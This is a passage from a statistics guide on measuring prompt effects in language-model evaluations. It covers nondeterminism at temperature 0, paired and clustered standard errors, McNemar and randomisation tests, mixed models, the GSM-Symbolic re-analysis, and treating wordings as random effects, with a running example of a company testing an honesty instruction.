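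Wang found the predicted trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about what short programs do. The total noise in comparisons between models was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from variation between questions at 0.2 and from variation between repeats at 0.8. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance could be different for honesty.

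A service between the researcher and the provider can also hide that a model doesn't support the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with graduate economics problems, tested this by sending GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5 through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. The request returned a normal answer instead of the error that OpenAI's own interface returns. When a paper reports "temperature 0", the setting may therefore never have reached the model.

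### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Even where the setting works, the same request can produce different texts because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model computes its probabilities from very long sums, so adding the numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the probabilities.

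*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces the changing order to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user can see or control. The paper rejects the popular explanation that the order changes because many processor cores work in parallel and finish in random order, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives bit-for-bit identical results.

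Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs chose different words and continued from there. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls the sampling but doesn't affect the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

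How much the texts differ depends on the model and the task. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model, whereas at a temperature of 0.7 almost every run gave a new text.

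Differences in the text sometimes change the score. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, accuracy on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The standard deviation would be about the same, 9.1 points, if a coin toss decided whether each answer was correct. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. Twelve set-ups give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a single run at temperature 0 was clearly not reliable for that reasoning model.

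*Wrong and More Confident* reports that DeepSeek R1 changed its final answer in about one case in five with the temperature set to 0. This is weaker evidence about rounding, because DeepSeek's documentation states that temperature has no effect on its reasoning model. The changes may come from ordinary sampling.

People who host a model themselves can remove most of this variation. When Yuan and colleagues switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, the differences on AIME'24 vanished. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant software so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 Feynman texts came out the same. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with the rewritten software instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a free program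 for serving models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that results can still differ between types of processor.

Identical outputs make a study easier to reproduce, but they don't help estimate $p_i$. A thousand copies of one honest answer don't show whether the model would be honest 60% or 95% of the time in normal use. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a non-zero temperature in several runs and reporting error bars, when resources allow. Someone who hosts the model can make these runs reproducible by recording a separate seed for each one and using software whose outputs don't depend on batch size.

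### Repeats compared with prompts and models

How large is the luck of the draw compared with the effects that prompt studies look for? Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured both. They asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 different prompts and 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt. An automated system rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged these ratings within each answer. They also counted the ideas. A statistical model then divided the variance among its sources:

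| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Combination of prompt and model | 12% | 11% |
| Repeats | 11% | 34% |

The third row covers prompts that work better on some models than on others. For a researcher who works with one model, this variation is part of the prompt's effect. Counted that way, differences between prompts account for about 48% of the variance in originality and 15% of the variance in the number of ideas. Suppose the researcher picks two of these prompts at random and collects one answer from each. If all the variation followed normal distributions, the answer with the higher originality would come from the better prompt about 86% of the time. For the number of ideas, the figure would be only about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

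These shares depend on the study's design. Every prompt asked about the same plastic bottle, so the study could not measure variance between items. The prompts' share also depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Several pushed for originality, for instance by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, but none asked for more ideas. A prompt that demanded exactly 50 ideas would have raised the 4% considerably. Repeats account for only 11% partly because each originality score is an average over many ideas, from about 14 per answer for Gemini 3 Pro to more than 150 for GPT-5.1. Haase and colleagues used each provider's default settings, so the share that the table attributes to models includes the effect of differences in temperature.

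They also found that the number of repeats needed depends on what is being measured. Mean originality stabilised fairly quickly, but they recommend at least 50 answers to estimate how often a model produces an exceptional one.

### Usually right and right every time

Which of two prompts scores higher can depend on how reliably the model must be honest to pass. Suppose each dilemma is asked ten times. Under the first prompt, the model answers honestly 80% of the time on every dilemma. Under the second, it is always honest on 60% of the dilemmas and never on the rest. The first prompt has the higher average, 80% against 60%. It also scores higher if a dilemma passes with at least six honest answers, by 97% to 60%. But if all ten answers must be honest, the first prompt scores 11% and the second still scores 60%.

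The formatting instruction that Meincke and colleagues tested on GPT-4o mini helped only under a strict standard, and the same pattern appears when it is compared with the polite prompt. The formatting prompt scored 14.6 percentage points higher than the polite prompt when a pass required 100 correct answers out of 100, 9.1 points higher when it required 90, and 3.0 points lower when it required 51. That last difference could easily be due to chance, so the data don't establish that the polite prompt is better under the 51-answer standard.

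Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for all of these requests. Even so, GPT-4o with the formatting prompt passed 17.7 percentage points more questions at the threshold of 51 than at 100, so it answered about 35 of the 198 questions correctly most of the time but not every time. A single run would have scored each of these as either right or wrong.

They also report that neither model did significantly better than random guessing under the strictest standard. That comparison is too harsh because it uses a baseline of 25%, the chance of guessing a four-option question correctly once. A guesser would practically never get the same question right 100 times in a row.

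A larger number of repeats, $K$, makes the estimate of an average more precise without changing what is being estimated, but it makes a "right every time" standard harder to meet. A model that is honest 80% of the time on a dilemma has an 11% chance of being honest in all of ten answers, and a 1% chance in all of twenty. If the company wants to report how often its assistant is honest every time, it has to fix the number of answers in the definition before it starts.

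## Comparing prompts on the same items

To measure the effect of its sentence, the company must estimate the difference between two shares. The model answers the same 200 dilemmas under both prompts, so the company can compare the answers dilemma by dilemma, and neither prompt can look better just because it got easier dilemmas. Statisticians call this *blocking*, after farm trials in which researchers compared fertilisers within the same block of land so that good soil helped all of them equally. When each block contains only two conditions, the comparison is *paired*.

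### The standard error of a paired difference

For each dilemma, the company averages the $K$ scores under each prompt and subtracts one average from the other:

$$d_i = \bar{s}_i(1) - \bar{s}_i(0)$$

The estimated effect is the mean of the 200 differences. This equals the difference between the two overall shares, so pairing does not change the estimate, only its standard error, which is $\sqrt{\text{Var}(d_i)/n}$.

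If the model is nearly always honest about some dilemma, both averages for that dilemma are high, and the subtraction removes what they have in common. Two things remain in $d_i$: the true effect on that dilemma, $\tau_i = p_i(1) - p_i(0)$, and the luck of the draw under each prompt. Therefore

$$\text{Var}(d_i) = \text{Var}(\tau_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1)(1-p_i(1))] + \mathbb{E}[p_i(0)(1-p_i(0))]}{K}.$$

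In the company's study, the true effect varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 0.15, or 15 percentage points, which gives a variance of 0.0225. The variance between repeats is 0.12 under each prompt. The variance of a difference is then $0.0225 + 0.24/K$. If each prompt had its own dilemmas, the variance between items of 0.09 would count twice, and the corresponding figure would be $0.18 + 0.24/K$. The standard errors in percentage points are:

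| Answers per dilemma and prompt ($K$) | Same 200 dilemmas | 200 different dilemmas per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| no limit | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The company would need about 650 dilemmas per prompt to match the precision of the paired design at $K = 5$ if it used a separate set for each prompt. Pairing helps less at $K = 1$, because most of the error then comes from random variation in the sampled responses, which pairing doesn't cancel.

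Pairing lowers the variance more when the same dilemmas are hard under both prompts. Miller shows that the reduction is $2\,\text{Cov}(p_i(1), p_i(0))/n$. If two prompts differ by only one sentence, mostly the same dilemmas should be hard under both, and in the company's study the two sets of probabilities correlate at about 0.88.

An analyst who runs a paired experiment but uses the formula for independent samples loses the benefit of pairing. At $K = 5$, each share has a standard error of 2.4 points, and treating the shares as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 3.4$ points for the difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case from model compression. Two versions of a model each answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on 10% of them, so the formula overstates the standard error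 by a factor of 2.2.

Anyone reading a paper that gives only the two shares and their standard errors can't work out the paired standard error, because it also depends on the correlation $r$ between the item scores:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_0^2 - 2\,r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_0}$$

With the company's correlation of 0.69 between dilemma averages at $K = 5$, this gives 1.9 again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the mean difference, its standard error, an interval and the correlation. It also recommends keeping the item-level records, which can be used to check whether a few items produced the whole result.

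### What pairing leaves in

More repeats cannot bring the paired standard error below $\sqrt{0.0225/200}$, or 1.1 points, because the sentence helps more on some dilemmas than on others. Only more dilemmas reduce this part of the error, as with the average under a single prompt. If the estimate is meant to describe only these 200 dilemmas, this part is excluded, and the standard error at $K = 5$ falls from 1.9 to 1.5 points.

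A standard deviation of 15 points is large compared with the average effect of most prompts. If the average effect were 5 points and the effects on individual dilemmas were normally distributed, the sentence would make the model less honest on more than a third of the dilemmas.

Pairing also does not remove errors that affect every dilemma in the same way. If the treatment prompt works only because it is longer, or if the judge scores responses higher for the style that prompt produces, all 200 differences contain the same error.

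### How much pairing gains in practice

Wang measured these components on more than 100,000 pairs of language models. He calls the variance between items *data noise*, the variance between repeats *prediction noise* and their sum *total noise*. Each has a paired version, calculated from the differences between two models on the same items.

His worked example uses two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. "Averaging" here means taking the mean score of many answers to each problem.

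| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for $p < 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8, but doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives unpaired intervals of about plus or minus 7 points on this test. That method can distinguish two models only if they differ by about 10 points or more, and many of the reported differences are smaller.

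Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, which is why averaging helps so much after pairing. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from repeated answers. The ratio was about one to six for two versions of one model, trained from the same starting point and tested on software tasks. With one answer per task, the better version led by 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive stages of training raised this lead to 3.5.

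Two prompts given to one model are probably at least as similar as two versions of a model. In the company's study, the repeats contribute 0.24 to the variance at $K = 1$, and the dilemmas contribute only 0.0225. The two contributions are equal when $K$ is about 11.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for papers that don't report item-level results. With one answer per question, the paired variance is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of either model. For the company, this gives a standard error of 3.2 points, a little below the true 3.6. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when the models do little better than guessing.

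Averaging over many repeats can make even a tiny difference statistically significant. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly, and another has a 61% chance. With enough repeats, the test will detect this one-point difference on these questions, however little it matters. Researchers need a separate standard for how large an effect must be to matter.

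### Related items

All the formulas so far assume independent dilemmas. If the company wrote five versions of each story, changing the damp cellar to a leaking roof and so on, it would have 1,000 dilemmas but only 200 independent stories. The effect would probably be similar across the five versions. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*, and the *clustered standard error* takes its internal similarity into account:

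$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

The analyst sums the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring. Unrelated deviations partly cancel, while deviations that all have the same sign do not, so the standard error is larger.

Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors on three tests, using scores from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. On MGSM, which has each of its 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. RACE-H also asks several questions per passage, but its ratio was only 1.10, so a test's structure isn't enough to predict the size of the correction.

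These ratios are for the scores of single models. A paired comparison cancels some of the similarity within a cluster along with the difficulty of the passage, so clustering matters to the extent that the *effect* is similar within each cluster. If the effect and the difficulty were identical across the company's five versions of each story, one answer to each version would be equivalent to $K = 5$. The true standard error would be 1.9 points, while the ordinary formula for 1,000 dilemmas gives 1.6. With 20 answers to each version, the true standard error would be 1.1 and the ordinary formula gives 0.6. The gap is wider because a larger share of the remaining error comes from the choice of stories, which repeats don't reduce. Clustered standard errors become unreliable, and usually too small, when there are only a few dozen clusters or fewer.

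### Intervals and tests

A *paired t interval* is enough for most prompt experiments. It extends about 1.97 standard errors either side of the mean of the 200 differences. At $K = 5$ this is 3.7 points, so an observed effect of 5 points would have a 95% interval from 1.3 to 8.7. The method works for any $K$ and for scores that aren't 0 or 1. It requires independent items, and enough of them for the mean difference to be roughly normally distributed. A few dozen are usually enough unless a few items have extreme differences. If the items are related, the analyst uses the clustered standard error instead.

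*McNemar's test* is an alternative when each dilemma has one answer per prompt, scored 0 or 1. It uses only the dilemmas on which the two scores differ. Suppose 35 of the 200 dilemmas go from a dishonest answer to an honest one when the company adds its sentence, and 18 go the other way. If the sentence made no difference on average, each of these 53 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 18 would be about 3%. A paired t test on the same data gives about 2%. The methods agree more closely in larger samples, and Wang shows that they use nearly the same variance.

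Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided version of the test because they only wanted to know whether compression had made a model worse. It detected a drop of 0.79 percentage points in a small Llama model, with a p-value of about 0.00002. The company would need the two-sided version because its sentence could also reduce honesty. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports how many questions each method fixed and how many it broke, along with two-sided tests. It counts unscored answers as wrong, so every method is scored on the same questions. Dropping a dilemma whenever one prompt produced a refusal or an unreadable answer could remove exactly the dilemmas on which the prompts differ.

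The number of changed answers is a poor measure of a prompt's influence. If the company ran the *control* prompt twice, about 48 of the 200 dilemmas would get different scores, only slightly fewer than the 53 that changed in the example. The evidence for an effect is the uneven split among those 53 changes.

Unchanged items add no information to this test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out questions that are unlikely to change. They found a way to cut one large test almost in half while keeping most of the questions that did change. This is a good way to save money if the company only wants to know whether a difference exists, but it inflates the average effect. If half the dilemmas never change, removing them doubles the average. The company would also have to choose which dilemmas to remove before seeing the comparison.

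McNemar's test allows only one answer per prompt, since pooling repeats would be pseudoreplication. A *randomisation test* can handle repeats and doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the sentence had no effect on any dilemma, the "treatment" label would be arbitrary, and swapping the labels would only reverse the sign of $d_i$. The analyst tosses a coin for each of the 200 differences to decide whether to reverse its sign, recalculates the mean, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled means that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean. With a single 0-or-1 score per prompt, this is the same as the exact form of McNemar's test.

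The analyst has to swap each dilemma's two sets of answers whole. Mixing a dilemma's ten answers and splitting them at random into two groups of five would still validly test whether the sentence affects any dilemma at all. But it would test the average effect poorly, because the shuffled means leave out most of the variation in the effect between dilemmas. Suppose the sentence helps on some dilemmas and hurts on others, and its average effect across users' dilemmas is exactly zero. In the company's study, mixing the answers would then produce a significant result about 10% of the time at $K = 5$ and 24% at $K = 20$, instead of the intended 5%. Swapping whole sets keeps the rate close to 5%.

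### Mixed models and the missing slopes

A *mixed logistic model* describes every single answer instead of the dilemma averages. With $t = 1$ for the treatment prompt and $t = 0$ for the control prompt, it sets the logarithm of the odds of an honest answer to

$$\log\frac{p_i(t)}{1-p_i(t)} = \alpha + a_i + (\beta + b_i)\,t.$$

The *random intercept* $a_i$ describes how much easier or harder dilemma $i$ is than a typical one. The *random slope* $b_i$ describes how much the effect on that dilemma differs from the typical effect $\beta$. Both are random effects, meaning that the model treats the 200 dilemmas as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much $a_i$ and $b_i$ vary across that population.

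The statistical model is useful when dilemmas have different numbers of answers, when the analyst wants to adjust for other features of the items, or when several wordings enter as another random effect. It needs repeated answers, because the analyst can't separate $b_i$ from chance with only one answer per prompt. It gives an odds ratio for a typical dilemma, which the analyst has to convert to report an average effect in percentage points. Dilemmas on which the language model is always honest fit the statistical model's assumptions badly and can make the calculation fail.

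Many published analyses include the intercepts but leave out the slopes. This assumes that the prompt has the same effect on every item, and it leads to pseudoreplication again. A linear version of the model without slopes would give the company a standard error of about 1.6 points instead of 1.9 at $K = 5$, and 0.8 instead of 1.3 at $K = 20$. With unlimited repeats, the model's standard error would shrink to zero. The false positive rates are the same 10% and 24% as when the analyst mixes the answers. At $K = 1$, leaving out the slopes does little harm because there are no repeats to miscount.

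The same problem arises when researchers generalise across models. In *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025) had five inexpensive language models rank ten products, articles or recipes for each of 1,600 users. They compared 20 prompts with a plain one, using paired tests for each language model and a mixed model for all five together. The mixed model had intercepts for users, language models and measures of accuracy, but no slopes. In that analysis, ReAct, a prompt that has the model alternate between observation, thought and action, was significantly better than the plain prompt overall. Yet ReAct improved accuracy by 12.0% on Llama 3.3 and lowered it by 13.8% on GPT-4o mini, and its average change over the five models was −0.3%. The missing slopes explain how an effect that varied so widely between five models could have a small standard error, but not why the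 estimate was positive. Kusano and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models, both of which did better with ReAct, may have had more influence on the result.

### The re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic

A dispute about mathematical reasoning shows how much these choices can matter. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 variants per template and tested 25 models. Most models scored lower on the variants than on the originals. They hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead replicate reasoning steps from their training data. The study compares two versions of a problem rather than two prompts, but the statistics are the same, with the template as the item.

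Their main evidence was that the original score often lay more than one standard deviation from the centre of the 50 variant scores. That standard deviation measures the spread between sets of variants but leaves out the uncertainty in the original score, which comes from only 100 problems. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* calculates intervals for the original scores. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, which solved 74 of the 100, the interval is about 65% to 82% and contains all its variant scores, which range from roughly 69% to 81%.

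Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, all with open weights. They fitted a mixed logistic model to each one's results, with a random intercept for every template. Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, but the change was statistically significant for only eight. Seven of these lost between 6.9 and 8.5 percentage points, and the eighth, Microsoft's small model phi-2, fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. Only phi-2's drop remained significant after a correction for testing 20 models.

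Their mixed model had no random slopes, but they made up for this by resampling. They drew 100 templates at random with replacement, fitted the model to those templates, and repeated this 2,000 times. Each draw kept all of a template's answers together, so the spread of the results includes how much the effect varies between templates. Their first analysis used the standard errors from a single fit and found significant results for two more models, although one of those fits failed to converge. Across all their analyses, the two methods disagreed 14 times, and in 11 of these only the single fit gave a significant result. Missing slopes would produce that pattern, but five of the 11 also had convergence problems.

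Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had written. In the original paper's example template, a child has 62 toys in the GSM8K version, while the variants draw the total from between 100 and 500. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, so the variants differed from the originals in difficulty as well as in surface details. When Długosz and colleagues included the sum of the logarithms of each problem's numbers in their statistical model, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight language models.

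Number size did not necessarily explain the whole drop in those four models. For Google's gemma-2b, adjusting for number size moved the odds ratio between variants and originals only from 0.42 to 0.49, while the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.08, so the estimated drop barely changed but became a little less certain. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio went from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size does seem to account for a good part of the drop. Phi-2's drop remained significant after the adjustment, but it disappeared when the prompt asked for a short computer program instead of a worked answer. This suggests that phi-2 could set up the problem but had trouble with the arithmetic.

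The re-analysis shows that the pattern of lower scores doesn't justify a general statement about language models. Most of the individual drops could be due to chance, some are partly due to larger numbers, and the clearest one seems to be a failure of arithmetic. The variants could still be harder, because the average drop over the 20 models was 5.3 points, and a test based on 100 original problems will often miss a real drop of that size. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models answered the same 100 originals, which may have happened to be easy. Długosz and colleagues tested each model separately. Resampling templates for all 20 models at once would have tested the average drop directly.

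The re-analysis covers no recent models and none with more than 27 billion parameters. It also leaves out the original paper's most dramatic result, that adding one irrelevant clause to a problem lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using new clauses because the original ones were never public, and found the large drop again. But when another language model checked the clauses, it classified only 117 of 945 (12%) as truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A second checker classified 36% of the clauses as irrelevant, and the drops on those problems were not distinguishable from zero either.

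## Variation between wordings of the same instruction

If the company observes an effect of 5 points at $K = 5$, its 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 8.7 points. That interval applies only to the seven-word sentence it tested. To make a claim about the instruction however it is worded, the company has to test a sample of wordings and include the differences between them in the margin of error.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

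*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 about this problem in psychological studies of words. In it, people do some task, such as typing, equally well with nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks a few nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. A second experimenter picks different words and finds a significant advantage for the verbs. Both results would replicate with new participants and the same words, because the first experimenter happened to pick easy nouns and the second easy verbs, but neither result supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

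The psychologist Herbert H. Clark named this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* in 1973. The fallacy is to use an analysis that treats words as fixed, which applies only to the words tested, and then draw a conclusion about the larger population they came from. An analysis that treats the words as random does apply to that population. In simulations, *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, found that false positives could exceed the intended rate at least tenfold in extreme cases. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) notes that researchers still seldom allowed for their choice of pictures or other materials.

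Ball and colleagues showed that changing how a prompt is worded can shift a model's accuracy by more than the usual margin of error. They gave GPT-4 lists of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked how often "mango" appeared, using 500 lists for each condition. On lists of 15 items, GPT-4 was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when it came after. The usual margin of error for the first figure is only about 4 points, because it accounts for the choice of lists but not the choice of wording. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the margin of error for any newer model would also leave out the effect of wording if the study used only one.

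In the company's study, the dilemmas correspond to Coleman's participants and the wordings to his words. Adding dilemmas makes the estimate for the one sentence more precise but doesn't show what effect other sentences would have.

### Dilemmas and wordings as random effects

Suppose the company tests several wordings, each on all 200 dilemmas. Let $d_{iw}$ be the difference in honesty between wording $w$ and the control prompt on dilemma $i$. A *crossed* model, so called because every wording meets every dilemma, splits this difference into five parts:

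$$d_{iw} = \tau + a_i + b_w + c_{iw} + e_{iw}$$

Here $\tau$ is the average effect of the instruction. The term $a_i$ describes how much more the instruction helps on dilemma $i$ than on average, and $b_w$ how much better wording $w$ works than the average wording. The *interaction* $c_{iw}$ allows a wording to suit some dilemmas better than others, and $e_{iw}$ is the luck of the draw. With $n$ dilemmas, $V$ wordings and $K$ answers per dilemma under each wording, matched by as many control answers, the variance of the estimated effect is

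$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{nV} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nVK}.$$

The second term contains neither $n$ nor $K$, so only more wordings can reduce it.

Let the average effect vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points, which makes $\sigma_b^2 = 0.0016$. The other values stay as before, with $\sigma_a^2 = 0.0225$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 0.24$, and for now there is no interaction. The standard errors for the instruction as an idea are then:

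| Wordings | Dilemmas | $K$ | Answers in total | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 200 | 8 | 3,200 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 5 | 20,000 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 200 | 1 | 3,200 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 200 | 1 | 8,000 | 1.6 |

With one wording and $K = 5$, the standard error is 4.4 points for the effect of the instruction across wordings, compared with 1.9 for the effect of that particular sentence. Using ten times as many dilemmas would lower the 4.4 only to 4.0. If the company instead asks each dilemma once under each of five wordings, it collects the same 2,000 answers and the standard error falls to 2.6, because a new wording averages out random variation between answers as well as a repeat does. For an operator who will use the original sentence verbatim, the standard error of 1.9 still applies.

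Assuming no interaction between wording and dilemma makes the standard errors for several wordings slightly too high. The company measured the variation between dilemmas with only one wording, so it can't tell how much of that variation would carry over to others. If half of that variance were interaction, the standard error with eight wordings would be 2.0 instead of 2.2.

A mixed model with random effects for dilemmas and wordings estimates all these parts at once, but a spreadsheet is enough for a rough estimate. The company averages the differences for each wording and divides the standard deviation of the eight averages by $\sqrt{8}$, which gives about 1.9 points. It then averages the differences for each dilemma and divides the standard deviation of the 200 averages by $\sqrt{200}$, which gives about 1.6 points. The square root of the sum of their squares is 2.5 points, which is slightly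 too large because it counts the sampling noise twice. Clark proposed an equivalent calculation, called min F′, which Forster and Dickinson found to be very conservative when items vary little.

Eight wordings give only a rough estimate of how much wordings differ, so the 95% interval should extend about 2.2 standard errors, or 4.7 points, either side of the observed effect. An observed effect of 5 points would have an interval from 0.3 to 9.7. With a single wording, the company can't calculate such an interval from its data.

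### Why more items make the intervals worse

If a researcher tests one wording and presents the ordinary 95% interval as an interval for the instruction, it will miss the instruction's true average effect more often as the study grows. With the company's 200 dilemmas and $K = 5$, the interval would contain that effect about 60% of the time. With 2,000 dilemmas, it would do so only 23% of the time, because it would shrink around the effect of the one wording tested.

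*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) simulates the same failure for an average score. Scores depend on the item, the wording, the temperature and the scoring model, and a naive analyst picks one wording, temperature and scoring model at random. The analyst's nominal 95% intervals contain the true value 42% of the time with 20 items and 7% with 2,000. When the analyst uses three wordings and treats them as a random effect, coverage stays near 55% however many items there are. The remaining shortfall comes mostly from the temperature and the scoring model, which the analyst still hasn't varied. Because Messing rescaled the three sources of variation to similar sizes to make each visible, the figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate how wrong published intervals are.

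### Allocating a budget

Messing borrows a planning method from educational testing called a *decision study*. The researcher runs a small pilot that tests every item with every wording several times, estimates the variances, and puts them into a formula like the one for the company. The formula predicts the standard error for any number of items, wordings and repeats, and the researcher picks the combination with the lowest predicted error that the budget allows.

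A pilot with 30 items, two wordings and three repeats takes 180 requests, costs less than a dollar by Messing's estimate, and usually shows which source of error is largest. For usable estimates of the variances, Messing recommends at least three wordings and five repeats. Even then, the predictions are approximate. In one test, projections from 30 items and three wordings were within 5.8% of the variance in the full data for one scoring method and 25.5% too low for another. Researchers should also run a new pilot for each model, because using one simulated model's variances to predict another's gave errors of 55% or more.

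Messing tested the method on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by comparing three strategies with the same budget. The first used one prompt and three repeats of each question, the second used one prompt and one answer per question, and the third followed the decision study. The two single-prompt strategies stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions. The third used the rest of its budget to test more wordings, and its typical error was half that of standard single-prompt evaluation. Its 95% intervals were somewhat too wide, containing the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, while the single-prompt intervals contained it 91% to 93% of the time.

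This result is compatible with Messing's breakdown of the variance, in which wording accounts for only 0.5% and questions for about 50%, because those are shares of the variance of a single answer. Averaging over 200 questions divides the questions' contribution by 200 but leaves the wording's unchanged. With one prompt, wording therefore contributes about twice as much to the variance of the average as the choice of questions does. Wording can be the largest remaining source of error even when its share in a table of variances looks negligible. Messing also considers the 0.5% a lower bound, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and they were probably more alike than sentences by different researchers would be.

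For the company, the wordings and the dilemmas contribute equally to the error when there are about 14 wordings. With fewer, the company gains more from adding another wording than from adding another batch of dilemmas.

### A test that flips wordings

Researchers who use several wordings can still get false positives if they average over the wordings and then use a test that treats only the items as a sample. Helm and Priebe demonstrate this with simulated market research in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026). They had ten models play shoppers, such as a 59-year-old professor with a high income. Each persona received a customer's remark, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and answered yes or no when asked if it would be interested in the product.

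To count false positives, they split 50 paraphrases of the sneaker remark into two groups and used two standard tests to compare the groups as if they advertised different products. The *sign test* counts how many personas prefer each message and calculates how likely coin tosses would be to produce a split at least that uneven. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the relative size of each preference. Both assume that the personas' preferences are independent. But a paraphrase that makes "yes" more likely tends to do so for many personas at once, so if one group contains a few such paraphrases, most of the personas lean the same way. With 50 personas, the sign test found a significant difference more than half the time for most models, although the intended rate was 5%. The rate was much lower with ten personas.

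Helm and Priebe's alternative is a randomisation test like the one for dilemmas, but with the wording as its unit. The analyst pairs each wording of message A with a wording of message B and, for each pair, averages the difference in "yes" answers over all personas. The analyst then randomly flips the sign of each average.

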